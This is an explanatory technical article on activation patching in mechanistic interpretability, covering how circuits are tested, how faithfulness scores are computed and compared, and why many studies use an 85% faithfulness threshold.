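# The 85% faithfulness threshold and the size of circuits in activation-patching studies

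## What is a circuit, and how does activation patching isolate one?

In mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, a circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular task nearly as well as the whole network. Researchers test this by overwriting everything outside the circuit and checking whether the network can still do the task. Performance usually falls gradually as more of the network is overwritten, so researchers have to choose how much of it a circuit must preserve. Many studies look for the smallest circuit that recovers a fixed share of the full network's performance, say 85%, and report its size. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, did this for ten tasks in five language models. The circuit for making a verb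 agree with its subject contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, while the circuit for naming the color of an object from a list contained 3.00%. Whether such figures measure how much of the network each task needs depends first on what counts as a part of the network and on what the overwriting does.

### The network as a graph

The networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every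 possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the vector they receive. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. A head in layer 9 therefore receives a sum that includes the output of a head in layer 2, so it makes sense to draw a direct connection between the two even though six layers lie between them.

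Together, all such connections form the network's computational graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output, and its edges carry each node's output to later nodes. A node's input is the sum of the outputs that arrive along its incoming edges. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the edges and the nodes they join.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counts 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, leaving out the input and output) and 32,491 edges. The edge count is so high because the graph, by convention, gives every head three separate inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value determines what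 it copies. Edges into heads make up 31,320 of the total. If each head had a single input, the network would have 11,611 edges.

So "1% of the edges" is hard to interpret without knowing which graph a study used. The choice of nodes matters even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew their graphs twice, once with heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Their models have 234 to 1,188 nodes in the first version and 229,376 to 350,208 in the second. Below, nodes are heads and MLP blocks unless otherwise noted.

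### A task is a pair of prompts and a number

A competent language model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a task using pairs of prompts like these, together with the expected outputs and a metric. The first prompt is the clean input, which calls for the behavior under study, and the second is the corrupted input, a matched prompt with a different right answer. For subject-verb agreement, the metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

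The metric should be continuous, unlike a count of correct answers. Suppose that damage to the network cuts the probability of "are" from 0.6 to 0.3 while "is" stays at 0.1. The count would not change, because "are" is still more likely than "is", but the difference in probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The fast methods for scoring edges also need a metric with a usable gradient.

The corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Both cabinet prompts are in English, are about a cabinet, and need a verb next. A component that only detects that a verb comes next has much the same output on either prompt, so swapping one output for the other has little effect and the experiment misses the component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of".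 Comparing these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that establish that the answer is a country. Strictly, then, a circuit found this way is a circuit for the difference between two kinds of prompt. Two studies that use the same task name but different corrupted prompts can target different circuits.

### Running a circuit on its own

Activation patching means replacing an internal value in one run of the network with the value it took in another run. The simplest use changes one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is to run the network on "The Louvre is in" and save the internal values, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one MLP block's output with the saved one. The effect is measured by how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a list of candidates for the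 circuit.

Patching is a form of ablation, which means overwriting part of the network so that it carries no task information. Some researchers overwrite with zeros or with an average over many prompts. Zeros are the riskiest choice because later components may never normally receive them, so the network can break even when the ablated part was unimportant. For this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from corrupted prompts, and most of the threshold studies also use them.

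To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything except the circuit. This takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the task metric.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but on every edge outside the circuit deliver the stored corrupted value instead of the current one. Record the metric again.

In the third run, the input to a node $v$ is

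$$v_{\text{in}} = \sum_{u \to v \text{ inside } C} z_u \;+\; \sum_{u \to v \text{ outside } C} z'_u$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $u \to v$ an edge from an earlier node $u$ to $v$, $z_u$ the output of node $u$ during this third run, and $z'_u$ its stored output from the corrupted run. If the circuit contains every edge, the second sum is empty and the run is identical to the clean one. If it contains none, the result is the corrupted run. The faithfulness score places a circuit's metric on the scale between these two ends.

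A toy network shows what the equation does. Take one attention head $A$, one MLP block $B$ after it, and an output. There are six edges: from the input to $A$, to $B$ and to the output, from $A$ to $B$ and to the output, and from $B$ to the output. Suppose the proposed circuit is the chain from input to $A$ to $B$ to output, which is three edges. With $x$ for the clean token vectors and $x'$ for the corrupted ones, the third run gives

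$$A_{\text{in}} = x, \qquad B_{\text{in}} = z_A + x', \qquad \text{output}_{\text{in}} = z_B + z'_A + x'.$$

$B$ receives the head's current output, but the final sum receives the head's corrupted output, because the edge from $A$ directly to the output is outside the circuit. Patching whole nodes could not make this distinction. The value $z_B$ also differs from $B$'s value in the clean run, because half of $B$'s input came from the corrupted prompt. If the metric still stays close to its clean value, those three edges are enough to perform the task.

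The test is much harder to pass because the third run recomputes $z_B$ instead of pasting in a stored clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If we paste the neuron's clean output into a corrupted run, the network outputs "Prize" again. The neuron seems sufficient by itself only because its stored value already includes the information the head copied. If we instead corrupt everything outside the circuit, the network still outputs "Prize" only if the circuit includes the connections from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

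Some studies cut edges less strictly, keeping all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. This lets in connections that the circuit does not contain. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two practices on a copying task and found that the looser one raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

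### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit that passes the three-run test is sufficient, meaning it can do the task while the rest of the network carries the wrong information. The inverse test overwrites the circuit's activations and leaves the rest of the network clean. If performance on the task then collapses, the circuit is necessary.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran both tests on a task that later studies have often reused under the name Greater-Than. The prompt is a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. The metric is the total probability of the years above 32 minus that of the years up to and including 32, so it runs from −1 to 1. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so the years from 02 to 32 also become sensible continuations.

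GPT-2 small scores 0.817 on this metric. The proposed circuit consists of a handful of attention heads, which pick up the start year, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the probability of later years. The circuit is close to sufficient, since the model still scored 0.727, about 89% of the original, when the rest of the network was corrupted. It is also clearly necessary, since corrupting only the circuit lowered the score to −0.366, which means that the model put more probability on impossible end years than on possible ones.

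One of these results can occur without the other. The best-known counterexample comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the other task that recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 for the intact model. Wang and colleagues overwrote activations with averages from sentences that contain three unrelated names. In later work the corrupted prompt more often replaces the second "John" with a new name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, or swaps the two names, which makes "John" the right answer.

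Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, but if the first child hadn't thrown, the second rock would have broken it anyway. When they scored each group of heads by how much damage corrupting it did, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they held later components at their clean values, so that nothing could compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups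 0.60.

A component is more often necessary without being sufficient than the reverse. For example, one that does a single indispensable step of a task is nowhere near sufficient, as Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks*. This is why the inverse test, which measures necessity, tends to identify far fewer edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models. The sufficient circuits were often large, yet corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked edges removed more than 90% of each model's performance. For the same task in the same model, a study that measured circuit size by necessity would therefore report a much smaller circuit than one using an 85% threshold.

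Showing that a task depends on a circuit is also weak evidence that the circuit is specific to that task. Li and Subramani deleted circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks and measured the loss of accuracy. When they found circuits with the standard gradient-based method, deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than deleting another task's circuit. The parts that the circuits shared were mostly MLP blocks that every task depends on.

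The 85% threshold applies only to sufficiency. Wang and colleagues also ask for completeness and minimality. A complete circuit contains every part that affects the task, including backups that act only when other parts fail and heads that make the right answer less likely (the IOI circuit has two such heads). A minimal circuit contains no other parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean the score on the inverse test, where a perfect circuit gets 0. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically claim to have found a collection of components that suffices for the task, not the smallest one.

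## How is faithfulness computed, and what does a score of 0.85 mean?

The three-run test gives three values of the task metric, all scored against the clean prompt's right answer. Call them $m$ for the intact network on the clean prompt, $m_0$ for the network on the corrupted prompt, and $m_C$ for the circuit on its own. In their ten-task comparison, Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}.$$

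The denominator is the distance between the fully corrupted network and the intact one, and the numerator is how much of that distance the circuit covers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used the same formula a year earlier.

An empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit made of every edge scores 1. A much smaller circuit can also score 1, but that only means it gets the same value on the metric as the full network. The IOI metric, for instance, compares only the logits of "Mary" and "John", so a circuit could preserve the difference between them and still rank "the" above both names.

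Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. A score above 1 means the circuit does better on the metric than the whole network, usually because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, reports such scores as overshoot and does not cap them at 100%. A negative score means the circuit does worse than a network with only corrupted information.

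### Why the zero point matters

Many papers skip the subtraction and report the plain ratio $m_C/m$. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the intact network, −1 for the corrupted network and 3.25 for the circuit. The circuit recovers 4.25 of the 5 units between the corrupted and intact values, so $F$ is 0.85. The plain ratio is 3.25/4, or about 0.81.

Suppose that in a second task the intact network again has a logit difference of 4, but the corrupted network still has 2 and the circuit has 3.4. The plain ratio is 0.85. But the corrupted network reaches half of the intact network's score without any clean information, and the circuit recovers only 1.4 of the remaining 2 units, so $F$ is 0.70. With an 85% threshold, a researcher using the normalized formula would accept the first task's circuit and reject the second's. A researcher using the plain ratio would do the opposite, so the meaning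 of "85%" depends on which formula a study uses.

If $R$ is the plain ratio and $b = m_0/m$ is the corrupted network's score as a share of the intact network's, then

$$R = F + (1 - F)\,b.$$

When $F$ is below 1, it equals the plain ratio only if the corrupted network scores zero. At $F = 0.85$, the plain ratio is $0.85 + 0.15b$, where $b = m_0/m$ is the corrupted network's score divided by the full network's score. Readers can convert one score into the other if the study reports $m$ and $m_0$.

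Even with the normalized formula, the choice of corrupted prompt changes what a score of 0.85 requires. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the IOI prompt by replacing the second "John" with a new name, so $m_0$ is near zero and a circuit that scores 0.85 keeps about 85% of the clean logit difference. Elimadi swaps the two names instead. If the swap reverses the sign of the network's logit difference but keeps its size, $m_0 = -m$ and the formula becomes $F = (R+1)/2$. A circuit with a logit difference of zero then scores 0.5, and a circuit needs only 70% of the clean logit difference to score 0.85.

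This is not necessarily a flaw. After a name swap, everything outside the circuit carries information that favors "John", so a circuit that makes the two names equally likely has already offset much of that information. But the 85% threshold for IOI circuits is a different test in each of the two studies. The same problem arises within a single study. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted prompts for subject-verb agreement reverse the right answer, as a name swap does, so their agreement circuits may need to keep a smaller share of the clean metric than their IOI circuits do.

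The zero point can also come from changing the network's activations instead of the prompt. Marks and colleagues set every node to its average over the dataset. They describe the result as the network's "prior" performance, when it has information about the task but not about the particular input. If half the subjects are singular and half plural, that average favors neither verb form, so $m_0$ should be near zero. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* gets its zero point for refusal by running the same harmful prompt with one direction associated with refusal removed from the activations. The study points out that the resulting circuit depends on the chosen endpoints.

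### Other scores that go by the name of faithfulness

The best-known faithfulness figure in this literature is a ratio of logit differences. Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the intact network's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance. Their formal criterion is the absolute gap between the two, so overshooting by 0.46 would count equally against the circuit. They overwrote only attention heads and left all of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks running. The 87% is therefore the performance of 26 heads working with every MLP block.

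The easiest faithfulness score to understand is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports this score for a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Each prompt lists objects in seven boxes, followed by a question about what one box contains. The circuit and the full model both answered 66% of prompts correctly, so faithfulness was 1.00. In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same heads had faithfulness scores of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.88.

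This score depends only on how often the right answer ranks first. A circuit could still score 1.00 if it cut the network's confidence almost to a tie on every prompt, or if it answered a different 66% of the prompts correctly. Guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time, and using that as the zero point lowers the lowest of the four scores from 0.88 to 0.85. But random circuits of the same size got almost no answers right, so 14% isn't obviously a better zero point than 0%.

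Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, test sets of MLP neurons in Llama-3 models. They apply the normalized formula to the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token. This ratio equals 1 whenever the right answer ranks first. Since they kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, any circuit that keeps the right answer first gets a faithfulness of 1, however much its lead over the other tokens changes.

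When a wrong answer has the highest logit, adding the same number to every logit changes this ratio, even though the network's probabilities stay the same. If the right answer's logit is 10 and the highest is 12, the score is 0.83. Adding 100 to every logit raises it to 0.98.

Naganna and colleagues also set the zero point of their scale with a different intervention from the one they use to score a circuit. They set the zero point by ablating every attention head and every MLP neuron, but they score a circuit by ablating only the MLP neurons outside it from layer 16 onward. This leaves the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so an empty set of neurons could score above zero.

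Finally, some researchers compare everything the network predicts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses the score

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where KL is the divergence between the full network's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when every edge is cut. A circuit scores well by reproducing the network's predictions, including its mistakes. It can't exceed 1, and if it is more confident in the right answer than the network is, it loses points. The test can be demanding. Khadka kept the 3,000 highest-ranked of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges for each task. On four versions of a task about completing the documentation of a Python function, even these large subgraphs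 scored only 0.85 to 0.92.

These scores can differ even on a single toy prompt. Suppose that after "The keys on the cabinet", the intact network gives "are" a probability of 0.60, "is" 0.10 and the neutral word "had" 0.30. On the corrupted prompt, it swaps the probabilities of "are" and "is". Running alone on the original prompt, the circuit gives "are" 0.45, "is" 0.20 and "had" 0.35. For scores that need a task metric, we use the probability of "are" minus that of "is".

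| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalized faithfulness | (0.25 + 0.50) / (0.50 + 0.50) | 0.75 |
| KL score | 1 − 0.057 / 0.896 | 0.94 |
| Ratio of accuracies | "are" ranks first in both runs | 1.00 |
| Normalized logit | "are" has the largest logit in both runs | 1.00 |

The circuit has lost half of the network's preference for "are" over "is", and it passes an 85% threshold on three of five scores.

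### Averaging over prompts

Real studies use hundreds of prompts and can combine the results into one percentage in two ways. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio of the averages. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, takes the ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios.

The ratio of averages and the average of per-prompt ratios can be very different. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 5 and 1.5. Both average 3.25, so the ratio of averages is 100%. The individual ratios are 83% and 300%, which average 192%. When the network barely prefers the right answer on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the circuit's output can change that prompt's ratio a lot.

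If $m_i$ is the network's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $r_i$ the circuit's ratio there, the ratio of averages is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

It is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with the most weight on prompts where the network is most confident, which makes it more stable. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they do in the example, where the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts and still gets a perfect score.

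The same thing happens with the IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calculated the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, which gave substantially higher percentages than Wang and colleagues' method. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case too.

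### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues' main subject is the ablation itself. They list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what to overwrite them with: zeros, random noise, an average, or values from a corrupted prompt
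- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from a clean run and destroy information, or from a corrupted run and restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges between heads at particular token positions, but had tested it by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead overwrote the edges outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. In the version that best fits Wang and colleagues' description, which uses the circuit's own token positions, the median score over prompts was well above 100%. So a stricter separation of circuit and non-circuit edges can raise a score, although it lowered the score in Makou and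 colleagues' copying task.

Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the score. So did replacing averages with values from individual prompts, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. The score was higher for sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than for those that name "Mary" first, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues point out that such results would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

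The sports-facts circuit shows most clearly why the replacement value matters. This circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. If we overwrite the whole network with averages, it picks the right sport about a third of the time, the same as chance. If we use values from a corrupted prompt instead, it is right 0% of the time, because that prompt always names someone who plays a different sport and so the overwritten parts carry evidence for a specific wrong answer. The circuit's own accuracy also dropped to 0% when Miller and colleagues used corrupted-prompt values. They note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the network recalls the fact rather than find every part the task needs.

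They found a similar sensitivity in a circuit for completing Python documentation. The circuit did much better when they overwrote the edges outside it with averages than with values from other prompts, and it did worse when they restricted it to the token positions its discoverers specified.

One reason for such differences is that some parts of the network give the same output on every prompt in the task. Niels and Iván, who wrote about circuit metrics during a research training program in 2023–24, give an example in which one node solves a task by itself and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. Suppose the circuit being tested includes the useful node and the −1 node but not the +1 node. If we replace the +1 node's output with zero, the total is off by one and the circuit fails. If we replace it with the node's output on another prompt, which is also +1, the circuit works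 perfectly.

Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. The program needs this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit if we ablate with zeros. If we ablate with values from corrupted prompts, the positions don't change, so the edge is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it with values from corrupted prompts, and their algorithms seemed to fall short. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the correct circuit exactly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once we specify how to ablate everything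 else.

### A circuit that beats random heads only with the right reference

Gao and Gao (2026) give a larger example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. In their task, a model is given up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and has to label a new one. The metric is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so a value of 1 means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely. They identified 67 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B and gave each group of heads a role, such as finding the examples that match the new sentence or copying their labels. To test the circuit, they kept these heads and the late MLP blocks, and overwrote all the other heads at the last token position.

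They first overwrote the other heads with averages over ordinary text. With rare made-up words as labels, the metric fell from 1.13 to −0.79, about the same as with a random set of 67 heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). Gao and Gao argue that the test was at fault. The averages from ordinary text were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages from the task's own prompts. Overwriting about a thousand heads with such values gives the network's late layers inputs they have never received, so it hardly matters which heads we keep.

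They next used values from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. By then they had added 12 heads they found by removing heads one at a time. The table gives the resulting metric, and both versions of faithfulness calculated from it, for rare words and for what they call symbol labels, such as "foo" and "bar".

| | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1.14 | 0.55 |
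| Circuit of 79 heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random heads, about as many | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Plain ratio | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Normalized faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Now the circuit clearly beats the random set. The circuit is more faithful with rare-word labels under the plain ratio, but with symbol labels under the normalized formula, because the network without any heads scores above zero for one kind of label and below zero for the other. Sampling error is also large. The 95% interval for the circuit's shortfall on symbol labels runs from 0.09 to 0.50, which corresponds to a normalized faithfulness of 0.28 to 0.87 if the other values are held fixed.

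A reference can distort the score even when it comes from the right task. Gao and Gao's dataset lists each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and their first version of the test took replacement values from the next prompt on the list. For symbol labels, the next prompt often had the same sentences with another pair of made-up labels, so the replacement values contained helpful information about the answer. The circuit appeared to beat the intact network by 0.49. With properly matched prompts, it fell short by 0.28. On another dataset, the next prompt had the same sentences with the two labels swapped, so the replacement values pointed to the wrong answer and could make a circuit look worse than it was.

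Researchers could keep trying references until their circuit passes. Comparing the circuit with a random set of heads helps guard against this. If the circuit, a random set and no heads all score the same, the test provides little evidence about the circuit. The result is informative if the circuit scores much higher than the other two under a reference that nobody tuned for it, even though another reference would give a different percentage.

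### When a sensitive score is still useful

Miller and colleagues would still measure faithfulness, but with an ablation that matches the claim. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should overwrite edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test those positions. The replacement value should also fit the question. Zeros are appropriate for an IOI circuit that includes whatever makes the network output a name at all. Averages over similar sentences are better for a circuit that only picks the right name once the network is going to output one.

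Wang and colleagues averaged head outputs over sentences built from the same template because they wanted to preserve each sentence's grammar. They used sentences with three different names because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would have retained the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect. Their 87% is a reasonable measure of how much of the average logit difference these heads preserve when the other heads' outputs are replaced by averages that contain the sentence's structure but not its names. It is misleading only when compared with a percentage that measures something else.

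This defense works well for a single circuit. It is harder to apply to comparisons of circuit sizes across tasks, because each task needs its own corrupted prompts and has its own zero point, even when the code and the 85% threshold are the same.

Faithfulness has a more basic limitation, even when the ablation is clearly stated. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a high score shows that a circuit matches the intact network's outputs when everything else in the network has been overwritten. The study compares pairs of circuits on faithfulness and on a held-out test of behavior, and sometimes the circuit with higher faithfulness does worse on the behavioral test. A better search algorithm can't fix this on its own, because it would only get better at finding circuits with high faithfulness.

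## Why do studies use a fixed cut-off, and why 85%?

Every subgraph, from a single edge to the whole network, has a faithfulness score, so researchers have to decide which subgraph to call the circuit. They usually choose the smallest faithful one. Makou and colleagues, for example, want a circuit to be as sparse as possible while remaining faithful. To apply this criterion, researchers must decide how much faithfulness is enough. There are good reasons to fix that amount in advance, but much less reason to fix it at 85%.

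### Why fix a threshold at all?

Many circuits would be huge if researchers required a faithfulness of exactly 1. Hanna and colleagues note that faithfulness rises quickly at first but reaches 1 only once the circuit includes many less important edges. Elimadi measured faithfulness at several circuit sizes in a version of GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the 1,000 highest-ranked edges scored 0.87, 2,000 scored 0.89 and 8,000 scored 0.91. The next size tested, 16,000 edges or about half of the graph, scored 0.98. Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as generally no more than 5% of a model, which here would be about 1,600 edges, so the subgraphs this method finds can't be both that small and almost perfectly faithful.

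*Skill Path* (2024) describes the same trade-off for individual edges, where it discards every edge whose effect falls below a cut-off. Only a cut-off of zero fully guarantees faithfulness, but it leaves too many edges to see what particular parts of the graph do. Researchers who want a readable circuit therefore have to give up some faithfulness.

Faithfulness doesn't always rise with size, however. In the same version of GPT-2 small, the score on the Greater-Than task fell from 0.94 with 2,000 edges to 0.87 with 4,000. The score can vary much more on a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a small circuit can compute a very different function from the full model and happen to agree with it on one prompt. Adding the right edges may then move the circuit's output away from the model's on that prompt, even though the circuit matches the model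 better overall. A search that stops when the score first reaches a threshold could therefore choose a circuit that matches the model only by coincidence, especially if the search uses only one prompt.

Fixing the threshold also makes sizes comparable. Suppose one task's circuit has 500 edges and a faithfulness of 0.70, and another's has 2,000 edges and a faithfulness of 0.95. We can't tell which task depends on more of the network, because the first circuit might need 5,000 edges to reach 0.95. If both circuits have to reach the same score, the difference in size at least shows which one took more edges to get there. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, needed this kind of comparison to follow circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

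Researchers can instead fix the size and compare faithfulness, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does in tables of circuits with 5% of a model's edges. But a circuit of the chosen size may not do the task. With one fast search method, the study's circuits for several versions of IOI in GPT-2 had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40 on the prompts they were meant to explain. We wouldn't learn much about how the network does the task from the edges in such a circuit.

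Measuring how many edges two circuits share also requires a threshold. Hanna and colleagues use intersection over union, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. To calculate it, we have to know whether each edge is in each circuit. The result also depends on the circuits' sizes, since it can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. If one circuit contains 0.71% of a model's edges and another contains 3.00%, their overlap is at most 0.24, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger.

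Hanna and colleagues would like to compare the importance of every edge in the two tasks, which would require no cut-off. But the fast methods they use are better at ranking edges than at measuring how much each one matters, and in pilot experiments, comparisons based on the estimated effects gave very similar scores for all circuits. Because the ranking is fairly reliable and the magnitudes are not, the practical option is to take edges from the top of the ranking and decide where to stop.

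The cut-off also affects how other measurements are interpreted. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) study whether language models use the same parts to handle factual gender ("the sister" is "she") and stereotypes ("the nurse" is "she"). They measure cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit found for one task performs another. Circuits for predicting a person's gender recovered on average 77.2% of performance on gender-prediction prompts and 72.9% on prompts that call for a pronoun. These figures are high relative to the 80% that a task's own circuit has to recover, but would look less impressive if the cut-off were 99%.

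A high threshold is also an easier substitute for a test of completeness. Tigges and colleagues say that their threshold gives them confidence that the circuits capture most of the mechanisms a model uses for the task, but that nobody has a definitive way to check this. The best-known method, from Wang and colleagues' IOI study, compares the circuit with the full network under many different ablations. Researchers seldom use it because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

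But the share of performance a circuit recovers can differ from the share of the mechanism it contains. Suppose that edges' contributions to the metric add up, and that edges favoring the right answer contribute 1.2 while edges working against it contribute −0.2, for a total of 1. A circuit with only favorable edges reaches 0.85 with 71% of the favorable contribution and none of the opposing one. Hanna and colleagues try to avoid this by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effects, so that opposing edges can enter the circuit too.

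### Where does 85% come from?

For each task, Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. They chose this threshold to explain almost all of the performance "without including a long tail of low-IE nodes and edges". IE, or indirect effect, is the change in the task metric when only one component is corrupted.

This is a good reason to choose a threshold that is high but below 100%. It would support 80% or 90% equally well, though, and the choice of 85% is a convention. Hanna and colleagues present no calculation or experiment that singles it out. They say in their limitations section that "varying this threshold could cause our results to change". They checked whether their conclusions held when they switched from edges to nodes or neurons, but they didn't repeat the study at another threshold.

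Recent studies also suggest that 85% was chosen loosely. Hanna was the second author of the 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which scored edges with the same method as the 2025 study and shared four of its tasks, but set the threshold at 80%. The 2025 study doesn't explain why its threshold is five points higher. Elimadi also uses 85%, without citing the 2025 study or giving a reason.

Among the best-known circuits that researchers found by hand, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the network's performance and the Greater-Than circuit about 89%. These scores may have shaped the field's sense of what a good circuit achieves, but Hanna and colleagues don't use them to justify the 85% threshold. Both percentages were results that neither group had set as a target. They are also plain ratios, so they don't translate directly into normalized faithfulness.

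*Skill Path* suggests how a cut-off might be better supported. The study varied its cut-off for edge strength and plotted how many edges remained and how much the network's predictions changed. After many deletions, there was a range in which the graph changed very little, and the study treats this range as the best balance between faithfulness and sparsity. Researchers could choose a faithfulness threshold similarly, by finding the point where extra edges start to add little faithfulness.

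Stopping where the faithfulness curve flattens would suit a study of one circuit, but it would make the sizes of ten circuits hard to compare. The curve for one task might flatten at 0.80 and the curve for another at 0.93, so the sizes would refer to different levels of faithfulness. A comparison across tasks needs one threshold for all of them, though there's no reason to expect that threshold to be the natural stopping point for every task.

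### Which thresholds do other studies use?

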